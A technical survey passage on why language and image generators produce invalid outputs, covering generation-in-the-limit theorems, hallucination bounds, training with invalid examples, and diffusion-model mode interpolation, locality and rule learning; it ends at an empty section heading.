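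Numbers can stand in for strings. Suppose the candidate languages are "all integers" and, for every $n$, "all integers from $-n$ up", and the lowest example so far is −7. If the learner guesses "all integers" but the truth is "from −7 up", every later example will fit the guess, so nothing will ever correct it. If the learner guesses "from −7 up" but the truth is "all integers", the adversary can keep giving lower numbers, and the learner will have to keep changing its guess forever. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that identifying a language from examples in this way is impossible in general. Generating new valid examples is easy here, because the learner can always name a positive number larger than any it has seen, which is valid whichever candidate is true.

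Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation in the limit is possible for every countable list of candidate languages, meaning a list whose members can be numbered first, second, third and so on. Their algorithm keeps a chain of candidates that fit the examples, each contained in the one before, and generates from smaller and smaller ones. The outputs eventually become valid, but they may come from only a small part of the language, like those of the learner that never names a new negative number. The learner cannot know when it has made its last mistake, because nobody tells it whether its outputs are right.

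Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, show that a generator must often give up some breadth to avoid invalid outputs. A generator has breadth if its possible outputs eventually include every valid string it has not seen. If the valid strings are all the integers, a generator with breadth must at some stage be able to output every unseen negative number. But by then it has seen only finitely many examples, which would fit equally well if the valid strings were only the integers from $-n$ up, for some $n$. In that case, the generator could still output the same negative numbers, and nearly all of them would be invalid.

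They prove that this conflict arises for every collection of languages that a learner cannot identify in the limit, which includes most collections of interest. Their theorem covers all generators that produce one token at a time, even if they call other programs, such as an image generator. It holds whether the examples are drawn at random or chosen by an adversary.

If the learner also sees invalid strings labelled as invalid, it can achieve both validity and breadth for every countable collection. In the integer game, the single label "−8 is invalid" permanently rules out "all integers". More generally, if every string eventually appears with a correct label, the learner can adopt the first candidate on its list that fits all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the true one will eventually conflict with a label, so the learner will settle on the true one. *(Im)possibility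 of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) finds a similar pattern for programs that try to detect invalid outputs. Detection is typically impossible from valid examples alone, but labelled invalid examples make it possible for every countable collection.

Complete breadth is a demanding requirement, and more recent work measures partial breadth. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) examines the share of the language that a generator produces over an unlimited run. The adversary and the generator take turns, so the adversary can claim about half the strings first, which makes one half the natural ceiling. Kleinberg and Wei had already shown that a single generator can reach this ceiling for every countable collection, if the share is measured by going down a fixed ranking of the strings. This is compatible with Kalavasis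 and colleagues' theorem because the generator never has to be ready to output all the unseen strings at once. In the integer game, it can safely fill in negative numbers above the lowest example as the examples go lower.

A generator can cover a good share of a language overall and still leave large gaps. If the adversary reveals −1, −2, −3 and so on in order, a generator that never goes below the lowest example has no unrevealed negative numbers left to generate. Kleinberg and Wei call regions with almost no coverage "sparse holes". In this game, the generator can avoid the hole by guessing one step lower each time a new lowest example appears. If the language does have a lowest number, this produces only one mistake. For some other collections, no generator can avoid such holes. Kleinberg and Wei show that the best local coverage anyone can guarantee may be any value from zero to one half,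 depending on the collection. When strings have two or more coordinates, as when a model represents text by vectors, a generator that does as well as possible for one potential target may have to do worse for another. These limits apply to every architecture because the game allows unlimited computing power.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) allows the generator to keep making mistakes forever, as long as they are infrequent enough. An algorithm can then handle some collections that none can handle with finitely many mistakes, even when the long-run share of mistakes must be zero. For every positive error rate, the paper also constructs a collection that a generator can handle at that rate but at no lower one. These collections must all be uncountable, because Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already shown that every countable collection can be handled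 with finitely many mistakes. The rules that can be written in finite text form a countable list, so this hierarchy of error rates probably has little bearing on rules about shadows or invoices.

They also warn that a generator can have a low error rate even though most of its distinct outputs are wrong, if it keeps repeating a few correct strings and only occasionally produces a new wrong one. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) considers a game in which the generator must also produce the more important strings promptly. Strict validity conflicts with producing a broad range of strings promptly in this game too, but a generator that is allowed occasional errors can have useful guarantees on both.

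### From generating to classifying

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, relate generation to an apparently easier task, which is to look at a string and answer whether it is valid. Suppose there are finitely many plausible strings, made up of a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. The test for this "Is-It-Valid" task is an equal mixture of real examples and errors drawn at random from $E$. Any language model can act as the classifier by accepting a string if it gives that string a probability above $1/|E|$. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is how often this classifier is wrong, the share of errors among the model's own outputs satisfies

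$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted strings and the total probability they have in the real data.

Twice the classifier's error rate is the fraction of $E$ that it accepts plus the probability that it rejects a real example. Each accepted error has a model probability above $1/|E|$, so the model generates accepted errors at least as often as the first term. For the second term, if the classifier rejects 30% of real examples, then the model gives rejected strings a total probability within $\delta$ of 30%. Each rejected valid string has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together they account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that total, and the rest must go to errors.

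The inequality assumes error-free training data and is useful only when errors greatly outnumber valid strings and $\delta$ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that standard training tends to make $\delta$ small, because otherwise the model could improve its training score just by scaling the probabilities of all accepted strings up or down. Birthdays fit all these conditions, with 364 wrong alternatives to each correct date and no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model, which has had only its initial training on text, to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. They don't consider such errors inevitable for every system, since one that combined a database with a calculator and answered "I don't know" to everything else would make none.

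$E$ can be any set of errors, so "invalid" here covers statements that are possible but false, such as a wrong birthday, as well as impossible ones. The birthday result is about missing facts, whereas a rule gives the classifier a pattern to learn. If the model learns that pattern, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ can be close to zero, and the inequality no longer guarantees any errors.

The inequality can also fail to reveal that a model is very bad. One example is the generator that produced all eight team records equally often. Four of the records are valid and four are not, so $|V|/|E| = 1$. Every record has probability 1/8, below the threshold of 1/4, so the classifier rejects them all and is wrong half the time. With $\delta = 0$, the right-hand side is $2 \times \tfrac12 - 1 = 0$, although the generator's actual error rate is one half.

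A model may also be unable to represent the pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, which are "out of" in both sentences. Its choice between "her" and "his" must therefore be wrong at least half the time across the two sentences, regardless of the amount of training text.

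None of these theorems predicts how often a particular trained model will break a given rule, such as one about shadows. The impossibility results show that no method succeeds on every problem of a certain kind, but a given network may face an easier problem, or its design may happen to bias it toward the right rule. The results about the limit don't bound the number of examples needed, so even the positive ones guarantee nothing after a billion examples. The inequality of Kalai and colleagues applies to individual models, but using it requires measuring how well the model separates valid outputs from errors.

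### Training on invalid designs

Engineers often have invalid examples because building a dataset of valid designs involves generating many candidates and discarding those that fail a check. In *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data*, Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues (2023) trained generators on both valid and invalid designs. They compare the usual approach of training on valid designs alone to learning a yes/no classification when every example is a "yes".

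Regenwetter and colleagues train the critic in a generative adversarial network to classify examples as valid, invalid or generated. An earlier method for using invalid examples has the critic put them in the same class as the generated ones. Regenwetter and colleagues also reward the generator for varied outputs, because models that train on invalid examples tend to stay away from the boundary between valid and invalid designs and produce only a narrow range of safe ones.

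The first experiments used points in a plane, with the diversity reward switched off. In one test, the valid points formed several clusters, each with a forbidden region in the middle. When the model was trained on 1,000 valid points and no invalid ones, 10.7% of its outputs were invalid. Using 16,000 valid points did not help (11.9%). Training on 1,000 valid and 1,000 invalid points, an eighth as much data as the 16,000-point set, reduced the figure to 2.0%.

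They then moved to twelve engineering tasks, with requirements that included published standards for concrete and for car safety. They trained each model seven times per task. These are the average percentages of invalid designs for five of the tasks:

| Task | Valid examples only | Invalid and generated in one class | Three separate classes, with diversity reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure vessel | 1.30 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
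| Welded beam | 1.74 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Car impact | 4.78 | 1.92 | 3.84 |
| Bike frame | 4.77 | 2.85 | 5.46 |
| Ship hull | 93.97 | 93.54 | 92.05 |

Each method that used invalid examples had a significantly lower violation rate than ordinary training on eight of the twelve tasks, though not the same eight. The older method more often had the lowest rate, but its designs tended to be less varied and less like the real ones. On the car task, for example, its similarity score fell from 0.883 to 0.844, while the three-class method scored 0.893. For bike frames, the three-class method did no better than ordinary training at avoiding invalid designs.

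Invalid examples hardly improved the ship hulls. Even after training on about 30,000 valid hulls, the ordinary model produced a valid one only 6% of the time, and the best use of invalid examples raised this to about 8%. *GLUE* (2025), a later paper on engineering design, describes labelled invalid examples as a "partial remedy". Labelling them also requires a reliable check for invalid designs, and anyone with such a check can also use it to filter a model's outputs or write the rules into the generator by hand.

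## How do image generators build impossible wholes from possible parts?

A diffusion model that reached its training goal exactly could only reproduce pictures from its training set. Any new picture from a diffusion model must therefore come from error, as Kamb and Ganguli (2025) point out in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. Some of these errors produce sensible new pictures and others produce impossible ones, such as trousers with three legs, so it matters what kinds of error trained networks make.

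### Why an exact fit would only copy

Besides adding noise, training shrinks the pixel values of a picture towards zero. At noise level $t$, training picture $y_i$ has shrunk to $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y_i$ and the noise has variance $1-\bar\alpha_t$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 for a clean picture to 0 for pure noise. With its sign reversed and its scale adjusted, the network's estimate of the noise becomes an estimate of the score, the direction in which a noisy picture should change to become more probable. For a finite training set, the exact score is

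$$s_t(x)=\frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\sum_i W_i(x)\,\bigl(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y_i-x\bigr),\qquad W_i(x)=\frac{e^{-\lVert x-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y_i\rVert^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y_j\rVert^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}}.$$

Here $x$ is the current noisy picture. The bracket in the sum is an arrow from $x$ to the shrunken copy of training picture $i$. The weight $W_i(x)$ is the probability that $x$ started as that picture, so the weights add up to 1. The fraction in front makes the pull stronger as the noise decreases. Kamb and Ganguli compare this to a guessing game, in which the sampler repeatedly guesses which training picture $x$ started as and moves towards its guesses in proportion to their probability.

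Suppose the training set is just the numbers 1 and 2, and the current value is 1.4. If we ignore the shrinking to keep the arithmetic simple, the weights are about 60% for 1 and 40% for 2 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight for 1 is over 99.99%. Moving towards 1 also raises the weight for 1, which strengthens the pull, so the value ends up at exactly 1. With pictures, the same feedback ends at a single training picture.

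Real models do make new pictures, at least if training stops before they start to memorise, so their scores must differ from this formula.

### Filling the gaps between clusters

In the two-number example, the best guess changes abruptly near 1.5. At a noise level of 0.1, the weight for 1 is 99.3% when the value is 1.45 and 0.7% when it is 1.55. Neural networks tend to learn a gentler slope instead, so for values near 1.5 they guess a number between 1 and 2, and some of those values stay in between.

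In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) observed this in a diffusion model trained on 50,000 single numbers. The numbers came from three narrow clusters around 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The midpoint between neighbouring clusters is ten standard deviations from both centres, so the training data had nothing near it. Yet a small share of the 100 million samples they drew from the trained model fell in the gaps. The share was smaller with more training data or more denoising steps. When they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2. When they replaced the network's learned score with the exact one, no samples fell in the gaps.

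In mode interpolation, a model generates samples that fall between modes, which are clusters of probable data. This seems to happen mainly between modes that are close together. With 25 clusters in a square grid, samples appeared between adjacent clusters but not along the diagonals.

A value of 1.5 is outside the support of the data, but no rule makes it impossible. Aithal and colleagues count any output in a region of zero or negligible probability as a "hallucination", which would include the Madrid camera's picture of the sun above the rooftops. Some interpolation is useful, and *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) cites earlier work that steered a diffusion model to blend attributes in ways missing from its training data. A half-smile from a model trained on serious and laughing faces would be one such blend.

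In their next experiment, each training picture was 64 by 64 pixels and had three columns. The first could contain one triangle, the second one square and the third one pentagon, each with probability one half, so no training picture had two of the same shape. About 5% of the generated pictures did. Aithal and colleagues argue that the network interpolates here in its internal representation, not between pixels. They mapped the activity of its narrowest layer and found that pictures with two squares lay between pictures with a square at the top and pictures with a square at the bottom. They made the map with t-SNE, which flattens high-dimensional data onto a plane and can distort distances, so the map is suggestive but not conclusive.

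They also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background, and some of the hands it generated had missing fingers or as many as eight. The hands in the training photographs were large and in full view, so the common explanation that hands in ordinary photographs are small or half hidden cannot fully explain the errors. The link to interpolation is only by analogy with the two squares, because nobody knows the exact score for hands and so nobody can check whether using it would remove the extra fingers.

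At each step, a diffusion model estimates the finished picture, $\hat x_0$. If in-between outputs come from steep regions of the score, this estimate should be unstable while they are being generated. Aithal and colleagues measured how much the estimate varied over a chosen range of steps and discarded the outputs with the highest variance.

| Data | Impossible or out-of-support outputs removed | Other outputs kept |
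|---|---|---|
| Three clusters of numbers | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Simple shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

For the shapes, these rates would reduce the share of impossible pictures from 5% to about 0.3%. The hands result comes from about 130 pictures labelled by eye, of which 40 had the wrong number of fingers. After filtering, roughly one in ten of the remaining hands would still be wrong. The range of steps differed between datasets, so anyone using the filter on new data would have to choose a range and a threshold, probably using labelled examples. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a remedy that acts earlier, by making the learned score steeper between clusters.

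The sampling procedure matters too. The DDPM sampler adds a little fresh noise at every step, while DDIM, a popular faster sampler, adds none. Both can use the same trained network. Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026) analysed both samplers in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, using data in well-separated clusters. Late in the process, a DDIM sample first moves onto the line between the two nearest cluster centres, then along it towards one of them. The midpoint of that line repels samples, but only very weakly at close range, so a sample that gets there late is still between the clusters when the process ends. DDPM's noise usually moves the sample away from the midpoint. In their tests on the 25-cluster grid, DDIM produced more in-between samples even when it took many more steps, and adding a few noisy steps near the end reduced the number.

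Ashiq and colleagues prove this for the exact score and present it as evidence that smoothing isn't the only cause. But their theorem covers only what happens to samples that get close to the midpoint, not how many do. With the exact score and arbitrarily fine steps, both samplers reproduce the data distribution, so almost no samples would finish there. It seems likely that in practice smoothing sends more samples to the midpoint and DDIM then fails to move them on.

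### Deciding each part separately

A convolutional network, the classic kind of image network, computes the score at each pixel from a window of nearby pixels, using the same rule everywhere. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best score such a network could possibly learn. The answer is almost the same formula as before, except that the weights compare only the window $\Omega$ around the pixel with the same window in each training picture:

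$$W_i(x_\Omega)\;\propto\; e^{-\lVert x_\Omega-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y_{i,\Omega}\rVert^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}.$$

The formula now estimates separately for each pixel which training picture it belongs to, and the estimates for distant pixels can favor different pictures. Kamb and Ganguli call a sampler that uses this formula a local score machine, which needs the training pictures but no neural network. Another version ignores each pixel's position, so a pixel's window can match a patch from anywhere in a training picture. A third uses position only near the edges, where networks usually pad the picture with zeros.

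All of these machines produce patch mosaics. Kamb and Ganguli prove that, if the process settles, every pixel ends up with exactly the colour at the centre of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. Suppose the training set has one all-black picture and one all-white picture, and the generator sets each pixel using only the 3-by-3 block around it. A finished picture is then any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own block. Stripes two pixels wide meet this condition, as do a huge number of other patterns, although every training picture had a single colour. The parts do not have to match the training data exactly either, since a block on the edge of a black stripe is two-thirds black, which never occurs in the training set, but is closer to all black than to all white.

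Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by giving the same starting noise to a local score machine and a trained convolutional network, then comparing the finished pictures. They adjusted only the window size at each stage, which they measured in the trained networks. They used small pictures of digits, clothes, faces and everyday objects. The paper's abstract gives a median $r^2$ (where 1 is a perfect match) of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best network on each dataset, and the detailed results range from 0.89 to 0.96. This is unusually strong evidence for a theory of neural networks because the theory predicts individual outputs, not just averages.

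The window shrinks as the picture becomes clearer. In the late stages it is less than about five pixels wide, too small to include both legs of a pair of trousers. The model therefore determines whether each area becomes a leg without information about how many legs the picture already has. The networks trained on clothes produced trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes, and the local score machine often produced the same mistakes from the same noise.

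*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* provides independent support. It combines many denoisers that each see only part of the picture. The results look similar to the outputs of trained networks and match them more closely than earlier methods did.

### What attention adds

Most modern image generators also have attention layers, which let the network use information from the whole picture when it computes any part of it. This violates the local theory's assumptions, but Kamb and Ganguli still compared their unchanged machine to an existing network with attention trained on CIFAR-10. The median $r^2$ over 100 pictures was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact score, which can only copy. Some of the network's pictures were as incoherent as the mosaics, and a few were coherent but looked little like the mosaics. In the largest group, the network seemed to have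 formed a recognisable object from the mosaic, often by separating a foreground object and smoothing the background. Nobody yet has a theory that predicts these changes.

A network that can use the whole picture may still learn to draw each part without using the rest. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, trained a network with attention layers on pictures of 16 brackets. The number of left brackets was always even, a parity rule like the one for the team records. The network soon drew clear brackets, but about half its pictures broke the rule, as they would if it chose each bracket independently.

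Their other test used pictures of four handwritten digits in which the top two had the same sum as the bottom two. Of the 10,000 possible combinations, 670 follow this rule, and the training set contained 470 of them. A diffusion transformer, which relies on attention throughout, followed the rule in about 90% of its pictures, compared with 20.6% for a convolutional network with some attention. But nearly all the valid pictures from both networks repeated combinations from the training set, and less than 0.5% of either network's pictures showed a new valid combination.

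Lu and colleagues also measured how much of a network's sensitivity was to the top-left quarter of the picture when it cleaned up the digit there. The share was always more than 75% for the convolutional network. They found the same tendency, at least early in training, in transformers and in simple networks that connect every pixel to every other. They explain that any two symbols in these pictures are independent or nearly independent, so seeing one other symbol barely helps the network clean up this one.

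This makes locality partly a matter of the data. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, go further and present evidence that locality emerges from the statistics of the image dataset. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) argues in response that neither the data nor locality is enough to explain what a model produces. In its experiments, changing only the number of channels in a network made the samples less sharp, and changing how the network handled the borders of the image also altered them. So far the evidence suggests that attention makes it possible for distant parts of an image to agree, but does not ensure that training will produce that agreement.

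### A limit on local generators

Some rules that each cover only a small area still require agreement over any distance. Every 3-by-3 window in a large map of coloured cells might, for instance, have to appear in an example map of a brick wall. No window in the example shows a horizontal line of mortar stepping up or ending. A row that starts as mortar must therefore remain mortar throughout, and a row two cells above the mortar must stay two cells above it. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Infinite Worlds from One Example*, call a row's position relative to the mortar its row type.

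They consider a generator that fills each cell by applying one fixed rule to random numbers within $r$ cells of it. Every cell has its own independent random numbers, and the rule does not know where on the map it is. For windows $N$ cells wide that are large enough to show the row type, the share $\varepsilon$ of forbidden windows satisfies

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\frac{1-p_{\max}}{2r+N+1},$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the most common row type. With 3-by-3 windows, a radius of 10 and two equally common row types, the minimum is $0.5/24$, or about 2%.

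The proof compares two windows in the same row, 23 cells apart. Each depends only on random numbers within 10 cells of it, and the two sets do not overlap. The row types of the two windows are therefore independent, and they differ at least half the time if both windows are valid. Whenever they differ, the row must change type somewhere between them, so at least one of the 24 windows from the first to the second is forbidden. This means there is an average of at least half a fault in every 24 windows, which gives the bound.

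The minimum falls only slowly as the radius grows, and is still about 0.25% at a radius of 100. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also prove that even with an unlimited radius, such a generator cannot both match the example's statistics and avoid every forbidden window. It could avoid them all by giving every row the same type, but then the map would no longer look like a brick wall.

The theorem covers convolutional diffusion models that draw fresh, independent noise for every cell at every step, provided that the canvas has no edges. Ordinary pictures have edges, which give the network clues about position. The distance over which noise can affect a cell also grows with each step, reaching up to 300 cells after 50 steps in the paper's own diffusion model. In a small picture, that distance may span the whole image, in which case the theorem places little restriction on the generator.

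Sharing random numbers avoids the limit. If every cell in a row has access to the same random number, that number can set the row type, so no two parts of the row need to conflict. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi prove that a generator without forbidden windows can vary the row types from one map to the next only if it shares randomness along whole rows. Using each cell's position would also prevent faults, but then the rows would have the same layout on almost every map.

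They tested this on twelve example maps that require long-range agreement. They counted a generator as successful if at most one window in a thousand was forbidden after a separate program repaired the areas around the faults. Their diffusion model succeeded on none of the twelve with independent noise and on eight with the shared input. On the brick wall, the shared input reduced the share of forbidden windows before repair from 22% to 1.2%. The theoretical minimum for a generator with the model's range is about 0.1%, so something other than limited range caused most of its original errors.

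*Sampling, Diffusions, and Stochastic Localization* (2023) demonstrates this more simply with pictures that are either mostly red or mostly blue. A network with a short spatial range did badly at keeping the colour consistent across the picture, but the same type of network succeeded when the sampling process also supplied the average of the whole picture.

In the brick wall, a disagreement always leaves a fault that a local check can find. A third trouser leg may leave no such fault, because every small patch can look like part of an ordinary leg. Only a check of the whole would reveal the problem, as with the Penrose triangle.

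### When smoothing helps

An output that does not copy a training example may still be good. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) divides outputs that are not hallucinated into memorised ones, which reproduce training examples, and generalised ones, which do not. Several theorems from 2025 and 2026 give conditions under which an inaccurate score leads to generalised outputs.

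These theorems assume that real data lie on or near a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. A greyscale picture of 64 by 64 pixels is a point with 4,096 coordinates, but the pictures of an object turning on the spot form only a curve in that space. A good generator should fill the gaps between training examples while staying on the surface.

The traditional way of filling gaps is to spread out the probability around each training example, but this also spreads it off the surface. Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*, show that smoothing the score works differently, because it amounts to smoothing the logarithm of the probability density. Suppose the training examples lie on a horizontal line in a plane. Let $u$ be the position along the line and $v$ the height above it. After adding noise with variance $\sigma^2$,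 the log density is

$$\log \hat p(u,v)=f(u)-\frac{v^2}{2\sigma^2}+\text{constant},$$

where $f$ is higher near the training examples. Smoothing averages this expression over small random shifts. If the vertical shifts have mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, the average turns $v^2$ into $v^2+\tau^2$. The extra term is the same everywhere, so it has no effect on the probabilities, and the samples stay as close to the line as before. Meanwhile, the averaging flattens $f$ and fills the gaps along the line. Smoothing the density itself would have increased the vertical variance from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2+\tau^2$.

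Farghly and colleagues prove an exact result for flat surfaces and an approximate one for curved surfaces. They model networks in a simplified way, by smoothing the exact score directly, so how well the results apply to real networks depends on how closely those networks resemble the model.

The three clusters of numbers at 1, 2 and 3 also lie on a line, and smoothing fills the gaps between them. The new values are good generalisations if the gaps are random zeros, and errors if they are structural zeros. Farghly and colleagues also show that different ways of smoothing can put new samples on different curves through the same training points, so the network's design affects which gaps it fills.

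*Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Shen, Hsieh and He, 2026) calculates how finely a model with a rough score can cover the surface. With $N$ training examples on a surface of dimension $k$, the gaps between examples are about $N^{-1/k}$. The model can cover the surface down to a scale of about $N^{-\beta/4k}$, where $\beta$ measures how smooth the surface is. If $\beta$ is greater than 4, this scale is finer than the gaps between examples, so the model produces new samples close to the surface. The proof requires a single connected surface, but pictures of four digits with matching sums form separate pieces, because a 3 cannot gradually turn into a 4 without passing through shapes that are neither.

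Samples can reach the surface even when the learned score is badly wrong. In *Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis*, Alieva, Iyer and colleagues (2026) prove this for errors of up to nearly 50% of the true score's length, in the most common version of the continuous-time process. Near the surface, the true score points to the closest point on it, and this pull grows without limit as the noise disappears. Even a much weaker pull is therefore enough to bring samples onto the surface, though they may still be concentrated on some parts of it more than others.

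This result does not contradict the experiments on mode interpolation, because it holds only if the error stays below 50% at every point. In the two-number example, the exact score at 1.55 pulls strongly towards 2 when the noise is low, while a smoothed score may hardly pull at all, which is an error of nearly 100%. Training does little to correct this because it averages the error over noisy versions of the training examples, and at low noise almost none of them are near 1.5.

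A network that draws each digit separately has in effect learned the surface of all pictures with four clear digits, so its samples can stay very close to that surface and still have the wrong sums.

### From small models to large ones

The argument that an exact score can only copy applies to any finite training set, but most of the experiments used small models and simple pictures. Aithal and colleagues used pictures no larger than 128 by 128 pixels. Kamb and Ganguli found a close fit for networks without attention, trained on pictures of at most 32 by 32 pixels. The theorems about surfaces concern idealised scores rather than measurements of any commercial generator.

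Large generators often work with latents, compressed codes from which a separate network reconstructs the picture or video. Each code can describe a block of many pixels, so a window of five codes may cover much more of the scene than a window of five pixels. That should help with nearby details such as fingers, but less with a shadow and the lamp across the street that casts it. Smoothing could also fill gaps between clusters of codes. *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026) applies the definition of mode interpolation to the latents of video generators, and *When to Lock Attention* (2026) adopts the variance measure for video diffusion models. The true distribution of videos is unknown, so neither the definition nor the measure establishes how many errors in large models come from interpolation.

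A written prompt gives every part of the picture the same information, much like the shared random number for a row of bricks. A prompt for a red picture should therefore keep one half from turning blue. But a prompt can coordinate only the choices it describes, and a request for a brick wall usually doesn't specify the height at which the mortar lines should run.

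## Which rules do image generators learn, and when in training?

An image generator can follow a rough version of a rule in almost every picture and still fail at the exact version. Han, Han and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* with 32-pixel-wide pictures of a sun, a vertical pole and the pole's shadow. The rough rule is that the sun and the shadow lie on opposite sides of the pole. The exact rule is that the centre of the sun, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow lie on one straight line.

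Let $l_1$ be the horizontal distance from the sun to the pole, $h_1$ the sun's height above the top of the pole, $h_2$ the height of the pole and $l_2$ the length of the shadow. The ray of light that grazes the top of the pole makes two triangles of the same shape, so $h_1/l_1 = h_2/l_2$, or

$$l_1 h_2 = l_2 h_1.$$

Suppose the pole is 10 pixels tall, and the sun is 5 pixels to its left and 20 pixels above the ground. Then $h_1$ is 10, and the shadow should be $5 \times 10/10 = 5$ pixels long. If the generator draws 6 pixels, the shadow is still on the correct side, but $l_2h_1/(l_1h_2)$ is 1.2 instead of 1.

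Han and colleagues set up three more tasks of this kind. For each task, they trained a diffusion model on 2,000 to 4,000 correct pictures, generated 2,000 new ones, and used a program to find and measure the coloured shapes.

| Picture | Coarse rule | Exact rule | Unusable pictures | Coarse violations | $R^2$ for exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, pole, shadow | Sun and shadow on opposite sides | Sun, pole top and shadow tip in line | 30.15% | 1 | 0.85 |
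| Two rectangles | Nearer one is taller | Distances fix the ratio of heights | 40.45% | 0 | 0.83 |
| Two touching circles | Different radii | Radii in the ratio $\sqrt2$ | 41.75% | 0 | 0.57 |
| Two squares | Upper one is smaller | Lower side is 1.5 times the upper | 24.90% | 0 | 0.79 |

A picture was unusable if the program could not find one of the shapes. The $R^2$ column shows how well a straight line fits the measurements linked by the exact rule, where 1 is a perfect fit. The same program found values close to 1 on the training pictures, so measurement error explains little of the shortfall.

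Only one of about 5,250 usable pictures broke a coarse rule, but only 10 of the 2,000 shadow pictures met the exact rule to within 1%. That standard is harsh, since 1% of a 5-pixel shadow is a twentieth of a pixel. The $R^2$ values are a fairer measure, and they show that longer shadows mostly appear where they should, with a good deal of scatter. Still, the model did not reproduce the exact rule precisely even though the rule was simpler than it looks. The recipe for the training pictures always puts the sun at twice the height of the pole, so the shadow's length equals the sun's horizontal distance from the pole.

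Longer training helped only at first. For the shadows, $R^2$ rose from 0.19 to 0.85 between 200 and 400 passes through the data, then stayed there up to 4,000 passes. Using ten times as many pictures, doubling the resolution, or replacing the 14-million-parameter network with transformers of up to 130 million parameters made no clear difference.

Han and colleagues argue that models succeed on coarse rules because breaking one would require producing something unlike anything in the training data. This can't be the whole reason, because the pictures of 16 brackets that Lu and colleagues trained on never had an odd number of left brackets, yet about half of the generated ones did. The strength of the training signal probably matters more. Training penalises errors pixel by pixel, and a shadow on the wrong side makes every pixel of the shadow wrong, while a thin shadow that is slightly too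 long makes only about one pixel out of 1,024 wrong.

The experiments grew out of failures in large generators. Han and colleagues asked six of them, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and DALL·E 3, for scenes such as a toy lion facing the camera in front of a mirror. None got the reflection right, because the reflected lion also faced the camera. The researchers made five pictures per prompt and picked out the faulty ones by hand, so the examples can't be used to estimate an error rate.

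### A theorem about separate patches

Han and colleagues also prove that a certain kind of network cannot learn an exact rule. In their model of a picture, one patch contains a feature of strength $\zeta$ and another a feature of strength $1-\zeta$, so the two strengths always add up to 1. The exact score involves estimating each strength from the whole noisy picture. Because both estimates use the same evidence, they also add up to 1.

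The network in the theorem has two layers and gives each patch its own neurons, which receive no information from any other patch. If the true strengths are 0.3 and 0.7, the network might estimate 0.35 from one noisy patch and 0.72 from the other, for a total of 1.07 instead of 1. The noise in the two patches is independent, so the errors have no tendency to cancel. According to the theorem, wherever training settles, the average squared error in the total stays above a positive constant, as long as each patch has many more dimensions than neurons assigned to it.

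The paper concludes from this that the training objective of diffusion models is incompatible with exact rules, but the theorem doesn't support a claim that broad. A network that could combine the two patches and reached the lowest possible value of the same objective would have the exact score, which obeys the rule. The networks in the shadow experiment had attention layers and could combine distant parts of a picture, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. It applies to a network that treats the parts separately, even if it could combine them.

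Han and colleagues tried to correct the shadows during generation with a second network, using a method called classifier guidance. In this method, a classifier learns to recognise a desired kind of picture at every noise level, and each denoising step then also moves the picture in the direction that raises the classifier's score. They trained theirs to distinguish pictures that obeyed the exact rule from near misses that obeyed only the coarse one. Guidance raised $R^2$ in all four tasks, but only by 0.02 to 0.10. Discarding finished pictures that a classifier rejected worked about equally well.

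The classifiers were the weak point. They had to choose between three classes (correct, and two kinds of near miss), and those used for guidance were right only 51% to 63% of the time. Those that judged finished pictures were right 60% to 80% of the time. The program that measured the shapes would have been a much better filter because it checks the geometry directly. Both approaches require someone to know the exact rule, either to write the program or to make the near misses.

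### When a model learns a rule and when it starts to copy

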